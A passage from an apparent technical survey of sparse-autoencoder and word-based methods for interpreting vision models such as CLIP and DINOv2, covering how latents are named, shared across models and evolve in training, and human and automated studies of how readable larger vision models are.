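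Lim and colleagues tested the importance of latents in CLIP by removing them. Replacing a layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%. Removing the latents most often active for an image's class then reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number at random made little difference until many were removed. The test used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the result doesn't depend on chosen examples.

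They used the same dictionary to study how CLIP adapts to a new task. MaPLe, an adaptation method, adds a few learned tokens to both the image and text encoders but leaves CLIP's original weights alone. Adaptation could make new latents active, or it could connect the same latents to classes in a different way. Lim and colleagues compared the most active latents for each class before and after adaptation on 11 datasets. The table shows four of them, using the classes on which MaPLe was trained:

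| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Latents high both times, per class | Newly high | No longer high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

On nine of the 11 datasets, adaptation made fewer than 0.25 latents per class newly important. Satellite images were the clear exception. For flowers, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points with almost no change in which latents were active. CLIP apparently already represented the relevant features, and adaptation connected them to the right names.

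This result has a built-in bias because the SAE learned its dictionary from CLIP before adaptation, so no latent would represent a new direction created by adaptation. Lim and colleagues repeated the removal test with SAEs trained on the adapted model and concluded that the original dictionary transfers. This shows that the old latents still matter, but it doesn't rule out new ones.

### What different models share

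Separate dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2 are hard to compare because latent 500 in one has nothing to do with latent 500 in the other. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one set of latents for three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary of directions, but all three use the same latents. At each step, the method picks a model *i* at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a sparse code *Z*, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of every model:

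$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\bigl\|A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\bigr\|_F$$

Here $D^{(j)}$ is the dictionary for model *j*, and the last symbol measures the total size of the errors. A code made from DINOv2's activations must therefore also predict SigLIP's activations on the same images.

The shared latents included colours, simple shapes, the division between foreground and background, parts of objects, whole objects and groups such as crowds of faces. The evidence for these meanings is selected heat maps and images generated separately for each model to activate the same latent. Thasarathan and colleagues also scored how widely the models shared each concept and how important it was, and the two scores correlated strongly. Their measurements suggest that DINOv2 has some features that the other two models lack.

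The amount of sharing is hard to interpret because the loss favors latents that help reconstruct the activations of all three models. A feature that only one model uses reduces only one of the three errors, so it is less likely to get a latent. Still, a latent can predict one model's activations from another model's code only if the two models have something in common. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that joint training found shared features that separate SAEs had missed.

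### How features form during training

All of these dictionaries were fitted to fully trained models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small ViT on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted SAEs, each with 960 latents, to its CLS token at all 12 layers and at many points in training.

To follow a feature, they record a latent's activation on 50,000 images and look for the same pattern at other layers and times. They apply the original SAE to the other layer's activations, and they also find the best match among the latents of an SAE trained there. The similarity is the higher of the two rank correlations. The first method can miss a feature whose direction has changed, and the second can miss one that the new SAE failed to learn. They count a feature as having migrated if the average position of its matches moves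 by more than one layer.

Features moved mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. In the regions with the most movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most about 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch moved to deeper layers. Deep layers also stabilized sooner than shallow ones. One possible explanation is that the network first computes a feature near the output and later learns to compute it in an earlier layer, so the remaining layers can build on it.

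Latents also became more specific. Järve and colleagues called a latent class-specific if its activation for one ImageNet class was more than twice that for any other. In a sample of layers, the share of active latents that were class-specific rose from 8% (70 of 825) after the first epoch to 33% (461 of 1,406) by the end of training.

These results average over all the latents at each point, so they don't depend on picking out attractive examples. But they come from one small model trained with labels, and CLIP and DINO may develop differently. Järve and colleagues leave repeated runs and self-supervised training to future work.

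### Whether features are directions at all

The argument for dictionaries depends on the assumption that an activation vector is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* starts from this assumption but reports several results that fit it badly. Fel and colleagues computed the best arrangement they could of 32,000 directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions, and no two had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.066. Training moved the dictionary away from this arrangement. Many directions formed tight clusters, and some pairs were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. Three latents were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

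These measurements cover the whole dictionary, but they may reflect the SAE more than DINOv2. An SAE reduces its error most by placing extra directions where the activations vary most, which Fel and colleagues suggest may explain the clustering. They therefore also examined DINOv2's tokens without an SAE. Within one image, the patch tokens occupied only a few dimensions and changed smoothly from patch to patch, even after the researchers removed positional information.

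They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures. A patch of rabbit fur might be mostly "rabbit" in a mixture of animals, mostly "brown" in a mixture of colours and mostly "fluffy" in a mixture of textures. In symbols,

$$x = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij}=1$$

where *S* is the small set of mixtures in use, $a_{ij}$ is landmark *j* in mixture *i*, and $z_{ij}$ is its share. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's activation can grow without limit. Here, the shares in each mixture add up to 1, so a token can only become more rabbit-like until it reaches the rabbit landmark. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the mathematical name for adding shapes together in this way.

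Attention gives some reason to expect this structure. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the outputs of its heads. But this reasoning applies only to what attention adds to the residual stream, which also contains the output of the feedforward networks.

Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it, as expected, because they consist of real tokens. In another test, mixtures of ten landmarks reconstructed an image's tokens better than the SAE did, but each image had its own ten landmarks, while the SAE used one dictionary for every image.

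If the hypothesis is right, steering should work only until a token reaches its landmark, because pushing it further produces a vector that DINOv2 would never create. Any dictionary trained on a single layer would also be limited in what it can recover. Fel and colleagues prove that the same activations can usually be split into mixtures in more than one way, so finding the right split would require information from attention weights or earlier layers.

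## How the features of a learned dictionary get their names

An SAE returns a direction and activations for each latent, but no name. Most methods for labelling neurons also work on latents, since they mainly need activations. With CLIP, a program can also compare a latent's direction with words without using any images, because CLIP's text encoder puts words in the same space as its final image vectors.

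### Matching each direction to a word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained SAEs on CLIP's final output and named every latent this way. The version for CLIP's ResNet-50 has 8,192 latents for a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ is the 20,000 most common English words, as in CLIP-Dissect. If $p_k$ is the decoder direction of latent *k* and $T(v)$ is CLIP's text embedding of word *v*, the latent's name is

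$$\mathrm{name}_k = \arg\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\ \cos\bigl(p_k,\,T(v)\bigr)$$

The published formula has "arg min", but this must be a misprint, because the text asks for the closest word.

The decoder direction is what this SAE would output if latent *k* were the only active one. If the latent represents stripes, its direction should resemble CLIP's vector for a picture of only stripes, which CLIP's training moves closer to the vectors for captions that mention stripes. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this method needs no probing set, only the SAE's weights and the word list. But it applies directly only to CLIP's final output, because vectors in earlier layers don't share a space with text.

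Rao and colleagues tested the names on 22 volunteers, who saw twelve top-activating images for each of 15 latents. For comparison, the volunteers also saw images for nine coordinates of CLIP's original output, which CLIP-Dissect had named. They judged that the latents' images had more in common and that the latents' names were generally more accurate. Latents whose directions were closer to their assigned word also had more consistent images, so a low similarity is some evidence of a bad name. But the study was small, and the original coordinates are again a weak baseline.

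The researchers then built classifiers on the named latents. Each classifier is a linear layer that adds up the latents' activations with learned weights, so a person can read a prediction as a list of names. In one example, the latents "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the prediction "ball pit". The table shows accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16. "Zero-shot" means CLIP picks the class name closest to the image, with no further training.

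| Dataset | Zero-shot | Named latents | CLIP's original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 41.2% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 91.6% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 68.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% |

The last two columns both use trained linear classifiers, and switching to latents lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. This shows that the SAE keeps the information these tasks need. It isn't evidence that the latents' names are correct, because the classifier never uses them.

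Rao and colleagues tested the names on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images always show land birds against land and water birds against water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. They trained a classifier with five latents per class and sorted the ten latents by name. They counted "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" as birds, but not the other five, "forest", "beach", "landing", "canoeing" and "clic". Keeping only the bird latents raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water. Removing the bird latents instead lowered both accuracies to below 29%. The names were good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, at least for these ten latents.

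### Names that are wrong or too broad

The naming method in "Clic" can fail because it always returns the closest word, even if no word is close. It named one latent "specified" although the latent's images had nothing obvious in common. A latent named "districts" contributed to classifying a football field, and one named "truth" contributed to classifying a brass memorial plaque.

Other names are too broad. Two latents received the same name for bridges, although one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the latents became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. A reader who saw only "lisbon" would probably conclude that CLIP had learned to recognise the city.

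A plausible name can be hard to check. In a photograph of a lagoon with no canoe, the most important latent was one named "canoeing". Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP or the classifier had learned to associate canoes with lakes. The latent might instead respond to the kind of water where people canoe, in which case its name is wrong. The similarity between a direction and a word can't distinguish these explanations, but one way to do so is to test how well the name predicts the latent's activation on new images.

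### Starting from the words

A simpler approach is to use words as the dictionary instead of learning one. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) writes each CLIP image vector as a sum of a few word vectors. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with the learned one in Discover-then-Name.

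SpLiCE's vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen from the most frequent ones in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. The researchers dropped near-duplicates and any phrase whose vector was almost the average of its two words' vectors. If the columns of *C* are the vectors for the words and phrases and *z* is the image vector, SpLiCE finds the weights *w* that solve

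$$\min_{w\,\ge\,0}\ \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

This is the SAE loss with the dictionary held fixed. Most decompositions in the study use 5 to 20 words. Weights can't be negative because a negative amount of most concepts has no clear meaning. Bhalla and colleagues ask what the opposite of "tiger" would be. Even real antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP, where their average cosine similarity is 0.72.

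This sum doesn't work on raw CLIP vectors, because images and text occupy different parts of the space. Pairs of images have an average similarity of about 0.3, and so do pairs of captions, but an image and a caption average about 0. A made-up example in two dimensions shows why this matters:

| | Raw vector | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Photo of a cat | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) |
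| "dog" | (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0) |
| "cat" | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−1, 0) |

The second number depends only on whether the vector comes from an image or from text. It is negative for both words and positive for the photographs, so no sum of the words with non-negative weights can match it. For the dog photograph, the best solution uses no words. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from every image and the average word vector from every word, then scales the results back to length one. After this correction, the dog photograph matches "dog" exactly.

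Discover-then-Name doesn't need this step because it only ranks words. An offset shared by all the words changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Even before the correction, the dog photograph is closer to "dog" (−0.28) than to "cat" (−1).

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the sum keeps enough information for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 67% to 66% on SUN397. It didn't change on STL10. With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched or slightly beat the original CLIP on three other datasets, but few people would want to read an explanation that long.

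SpLiCE is useful for examining datasets because it needs no training beyond CLIP's own. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while "man" had "uniform" and "tuxedo". The researchers looked through the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. SpLiCE also associated monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs in ImageNet's validation set did contain purple flowers.

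*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) had already used CLIP's text encoder to name attention heads. In a CLIP ViT, the last four attention layers have most of the direct effect on the image vector. For each head in those layers, an algorithm called TextSpan searches 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT for the one that accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that sentence's direction from the output and repeats. Keeping only 60 described directions per head and replacing everything else with its average lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 72.8%. Some heads specialised in colours, shapes, counting or locations. Removing the location heads raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9%, while removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best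 of five trials. Other heads had no clear role, perhaps because the list of sentences didn't include the right description.

### Features that have no word

A fixed vocabulary means every explanation is made of words, but it can hide whatever those words don't cover. This risk is greater with SpLiCE than with Discover-then-Name. If CLIP has learned a visual feature with no name, an SAE may still give it a latent, and a person can look at the images that activate that latent. A researcher can also leave a latent unnamed if its closest word is too far away, as Rao and colleagues did in one test. Every direction in SpLiCE has a name, so the feature either shows up as a mixture of other words or is left in the reconstruction error.

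SpLiCE can sometimes describe a class well with a mixture of words, such as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog" for curly-coated retrievers. It does less well with species such as the red-breasted merganser, which are hard to describe in one or two words. Adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy on ImageNet considerably, so the original vocabulary had left out distinctions that CLIP makes.

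The reconstruction error is also large. SpLiCE often reconstructs image vectors no better, by cosine similarity, than a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is "noise" with no meaning, because classification accuracy stays high. That may be true of much of it, but the classification tests only require CLIP to distinguish classes that already have names, so they would miss a meaningful visual feature without a name.

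Discovering features first is therefore better for finding out what CLIP has learned, while SpLiCE is quicker for questions people can already put into words. However, the SAEs in *Discover-then-Name*, which were trained on about three million web images, found few fine-grained concepts, such as the body parts of birds.

### Describing features of DINO

Since DINO has no text encoder, one option is to show a latent's images to a language model that accepts pictures, as Daujotas did for CLIP with Gemini. The descriptions can then be any length and use any words.

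Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, used this approach to describe the physical traits of insects and related animals. They trained an SAE on DINOv2's activations for a large collection of specimen photographs. One of its latents responds to wings and another to antennae. For each species, they kept the latents whose share of all activations was larger in that species than in its genus, the next group up, and required each share to exceed a minimum. With a minimum of 0.3%, a hypothetical latent with shares of 1.2% in the species and 0.5% in the genus would qualify.

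The program then draws a box around the region where the latent is active. It shows three boxed photographs of the species to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, and asks it to describe the trait. This produced about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images. DINOv2 and the SAE take about 7 milliseconds per image to find the regions, while the language model takes 4.6 seconds per description.

Three experts rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method on a five-point scale. When each prompt had three photographs, the average was 3.91 with the SAE's boxes and 3.15 without them. Without boxes, the language model tended to list every part of the animal. For the spider *Agyneta straminicola*, it described the head, thorax, abdomen and legs, while the boxed version gave only "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." This is more focused but would also fit many other species.

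A second test also leaves doubt about how much the descriptions add. Pahuja and colleagues used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, and its accuracy at identifying insect species rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the species names of the same images raised it to 39.6%, so nearly all of the gain could be achieved without trait descriptions.

The descriptions are of images rather than latents. That may be enough for a biologist who wants to know what is in a photograph, but someone studying DINOv2 would still have to combine many descriptions into one label for each latent. Open-ended text also has no built-in measure of fit like the similarity score in Discover-then-Name.

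### Borrowing names from a language model

Researchers have already labelled many SAE latents in language models, and Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse those labels for images. Their method, VISTA, starts from the same design as LLaVA, in which a small layer called a projector converts the vision encoder's tokens into vectors that a language model can process. Here the projector is linear. VISTA trains only the projector, with the loss

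$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\bigl\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\bigr\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers and captions. In the second term, $e^l$ is the set of image tokens at layer *l* of the language model, $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is an SAE trained earlier on text at that layer, and *M* is the set of layers used. This term trains the projector to produce tokens that the text SAE can reconstruct. If a patch of a photograph then activates the latent labelled "dog", the patch gets that label.

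To measure how often this works, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active latents at each layer and asked a language model whether at least one of their labels matched something visible in the image. The test is lenient because two of the three labels can be wrong. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the extra term roughly tripled the match rate on average.

When a feature's label named an object, the most active token fell inside that object's box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20.1% for CLIP, using the same language model. CLIP's features are easier to name through its text encoder, but DINOv2 is much better for finding where a named feature is in the image.

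Steering gave stronger evidence that the labels reflect how the language model interprets the features. Kravets and colleagues took the patches that showed an object and either subtracted that object's direction or added another object's. A language model scored the new descriptions of 100 images from 0 to 2, giving a 2 if the object changed and the description contained no invented details. DINOv2 with VISTA averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 when the projector was trained without the SAE term. The best results from steering SAEs inside CLIP were 1.06 and 0.99. VISTA with CLIP scored only 0.40 and 0.18, so VISTA's advantage over those methods depends on DINOv2.

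VISTA's names apply to image tokens inside the language model, after the projector has changed them to suit the text SAE. They show how the language model can read DINOv2's output, which may differ from how DINOv2 itself organises what it has learned. The vocabulary is still limited, this time to the concepts the SAE learned from text. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader latent instead, much as *Discover-then-Name* gave both kinds of bridge the same name.

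## The case that larger vision models have stayed hard to read

A labelling program can return a word for any neuron, even one whose behaviour nobody could make sense of, so counting labels shows little about how readable a model is. Zimmermann, Klein, Klindt and Brendel measured readability more directly, by testing whether people who have studied a neuron's top-activating images can predict what else will activate it. They found no sign that newer and larger models are easier to read, which is the best evidence for the sceptical view of automation.

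There were two reasons to expect larger vision models to be easier to read. Models trained on more data make mistakes that are more like people's, so their features might also be more familiar. Larger models also have more neurons, so there is less need to store several features in each one.

### A choice between two images

In the 2023 experiment, each trial tests one neuron. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate it, and the other shows nine with the lowest activations. Between them are two new images, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants don't have to name what the neuron responds to, so it can score well even if that is hard to put into words.

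Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. The models also differed in architecture and training data. Two CLIP models were trained on 400 million captioned images, while others were trained only on ImageNet. The researchers picked at least 84 neurons at random from each model, and about 30 people judged each neuron. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons and analysed the 76,000 that passed attention checks.

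With natural images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse, though most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but didn't predict how readable their neurons were. Neither did a measure of how closely a model's decisions matched people's.

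This is better evidence against a large improvement than against a small one. The researchers chose the number of neurons so that they could detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, which they considered large enough to matter in practice.

The averages also don't show that later layers in both CLIP models were clearly more readable than earlier ones. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers easier to read at the expense of earlier ones. That would help people who label parts of CLIP, since they mostly work on its last few layers.

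### Less extreme images

The 80% score came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images came from the very ends of the neuron's activation range. The researchers repeated the task for ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50, keeping the same reference images but taking the new ones from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, with correspondingly less extreme images at the low end.

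People did much worse even at the 99th percentile, which is still a strong activation, although about 12,000 images in a collection the size of ImageNet would activate the neuron more. With synthetic reference images, people performed close to chance. Neurons that were easy to read in the first version were often hard to read in the others, so people did not necessarily understand the easy neurons well.

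The harder task would be unfair if a neuron behaved one way at the very top of its activation range and another way below it. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 GoogLeNet neurons for this and found that the activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This check is limited, partly because they ran the harder task on other models. A smooth range of activations can also contain different kinds of image at different levels, as it does for CLIP's East Africa neuron. But if that is common, it is a problem for automatic labels too, since most of them rely on top-activating images.

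### Replacing the participants

Human experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an existing model, DreamSim, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). DreamSim was trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between an image and a set, the method calculates

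$$D = \bigl[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\bigr]-\bigl[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\bigr], \qquad p=\sigma(\alpha D)$$

The number *D* is large when each new image resembles its own set more than the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns *D* into a probability *p* of choosing correctly, which is 0.5 when *D* is zero. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the method is, and the researchers fitted it to human answers on 5% of the neurons from the earlier experiment.

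The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but the formula can't produce the reported scores with that value. These similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *D* is at most 4 and the score at most about 0.65, yet the paper reports averages of 0.99 for some groups of neurons. The researchers probably divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying.

Suppose that in one trial the strongly activating image has a similarity of 0.60 to $E^+$ and 0.25 to $E^-$, while the weakly activating image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.35. Then *D* is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40. Multiplying *D* by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.52, barely better than guessing, even though the images are easy to tell apart. Dividing *D* by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.92.

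The score's correlation with human scores across the models was 0.98, but this covers only 14 experimental conditions, and two older and weaker measures of image similarity did just as well.

Across individual neurons, which is a harder test, the correlation was 0.80, while the older measures reached only about 0.5 and 0.7. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human scores limits any method to a correlation of about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the best possible result. If people would choose correctly for a neuron 80% of the time in the long run, an average of 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

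They then used the score to make predictions about new neurons. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring neurons averaged 0.99 in both models, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 people did the task on these neurons, their results were close to the predictions. So the score is a good substitute for people on this task, though this doesn't show how useful the task itself is.

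### Seventy million units

The researchers computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 models. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Nearly all the models came from timm, a public library of image models. The average score ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet came first.

More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation between accuracy and average score of −0.5 to −0.6, depending on the method. In 2023 the same group found no relation for natural images, but they tested only nine models and could easily have missed a correlation of this size.

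A developer may not have to give up much readability to get an accurate model. The table shows five of the models that no other model beat on both accuracy and score.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 (one of several versions) | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small (a vision transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
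| CAFormer-B36 (convolution and attention) | 88.1% | 0.864 |

EVA-02 is 16 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its score is less than 0.02 lower. Most of the accurate models score lower than their accuracy requires, which suggests that something other than accuracy causes part of the decline.

Models differ mostly in their least readable units. The most readable units score about 0.95 in almost every model, but some models also have a second large group that scores just above 0.5, where even DreamSim can hardly distinguish the two images. Someone who looked only at the clearest neurons in each model would therefore see little difference between a readable model and an unreadable one.

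Scores also varied within models. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that, and fell again in the last tenth. Linear and convolutional layers scored higher than layers that only rescale activations, so a model's average depends partly on which kinds of layers it has.

Wider layers also scored higher, as superposition would predict if neurons in wider layers are shared by fewer features. Bau and colleagues had found something similar when they tripled the width of a layer in AlexNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by relative width, the correlation between width and score was 0.94. Across individual layers it was only 0.26, because averaging over large groups hides most of the variation. Width may also stand in for depth, since later layers in convolutional networks are usually wider. The researchers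 take the result as a hint that widening a network would make it more readable, but a proper test would require training the same network at several widths.

### Readable features may just be simple ones

Another experiment makes the decline look less worrying. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and calculated its score after each one. The score was above 0.5 even before training, apparently because many untrained units responded to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then fell for the rest of training as the network became more accurate.

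Their explanation is that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A detector for blue, for example, is easy to recognise and helps a little with identifying fish. A detector for one particular kind of fish is more useful, but it is harder to work out what it responds to from nine pictures. If this is right, a high score partly reflects how simple a model's features are, and a classifier that only detects colours would be of little use.

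This also makes the score a risky training target. The researchers hope developers will eventually optimise models for readability, but warn that a model could score well while its workings remain hard to understand.

### Solving the task by elimination

The task has another problem, which affects comparisons between models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants can choose correctly without knowing what activates a neuron. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the other must be the answer.

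They tested this by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. With the original reference images, the scores were 83% and 80%. That puts ResNet-50 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order.

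The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Another reasonable method is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Both models then score 57%. Differences of a few points between models therefore probably don't mean much. GoogLeNet ranks first by only a few points, and its baseline is unknown because Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two models.

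The same doubt applies to the MIS, which uses the weakly activating images in the same way. The finding that people do much worse with less extreme images is less open to this doubt, because it comes from comparisons within each model.

### What a supporter of dictionaries can accept

All of these results concern single units, which superposition should make hard to read even when the features themselves are clear. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes features correspond to individual units. They argue that this assumption can't be entirely wrong, since people do better than chance, but that other arrangements are still possible. Someone who favours sparse autoencoders can therefore accept these results and treat the many unreadable units in some models as a reason to stop labelling neurons.

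The results for transformers are particularly easy to accept because some of the units were coordinates with less reason to be meaningful than feedforward neurons. The 2024 paper's examples from the human experiment include an output of a normalisation layer in ViT-B/32 and one of the numbers that a feedforward layer adds to the residual stream in CLIP's ViT-B/32.

Colin and colleagues tested whether newer models look easier to read once an SAE has replaced the neurons, which is the better question for this side of the debate. For each of six vision transformers, they trained an SAE on the final layer's patch tokens, with 38 active latents per token and ten times as many latents as dimensions. They then found the three latents that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet photographs from a wide range of categories. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different latents per model.

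Participants saw a synthetic image for a latent and nine of its top-activating images, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. Clicking a spot with average activation scored 50, and clicking the peak scored 100. Others described the latent in their own words. The researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were and used CLIP to check that the descriptions fitted the images. In neither task could participants succeed by ruling out a wrong image. The analysis includes 377 people and about 13,400 responses, and the table gives the median for each model.

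| Model | Finding the location | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The latents of CLIP, SigLIP and both versions of DINO were harder to understand than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size, so studying latents didn't make the newer models more readable than the older kind. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, although these scored lowest on both location and agreement. That is a reason to be careful with impressive galleries of DINOv2 features.

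However, this study may favour the supervised models. It used ImageNet photographs and chose latents by how much they mattered for sorting the photographs into ImageNet's categories, which is close to what those models were trained to do. It also used the same SAE settings for all six models, which may suit some models much better than others.

Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to show that. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, similar to the correlation across 835 models, and fell short of statistical significance only because the sample was so small. The only direct comparison of size is evidence against the view that larger models have stayed hard to read. People found the latents of ViT-B, which is about four times as large as ViT-S, easier to locate and agreed more about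 what they were.

None of these human experiments tested a model close in size to the largest vision models. Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't test one model with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times the size of their largest, because its weights were not public. Colin and colleagues tested nothing larger than ViT-B. The 835 models evaluated with the automated score include larger CLIP transformers, with around 300 million parameters, but only in versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. The claim that scale doesn't make vision models easier to read is therefore well supported for small and medium-sized models but mostly an extrapolation for the largest ones.

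How a model is trained may matter more than its size. In Colin and colleagues' study, latents were easier to understand in models whose latents were active in small, well-defined parts of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location scores. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on location. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no similar relation among single neurons in convolutional networks, so it may hold only for latents, or only for differences between models. Latents were also easier to understand in models that grouped objects into broad categories as people do. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares DINOv2 with a version trained to match human judgements of similarity and reports a trend in the same direction.

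## Are the automatic labels correct?

When a neuron's 20 top-activating images all show dogs, "dog" and "animal" describe them equally well. Only other images can distinguish between the two labels. If the neuron stays inactive on cats and horses, "animal" is wrong. But the crowd workers who rated labels from Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) saw only top-activating images.

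Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images and the neuron is active on 400 of them. With made-up counts, three labels might compare like this:

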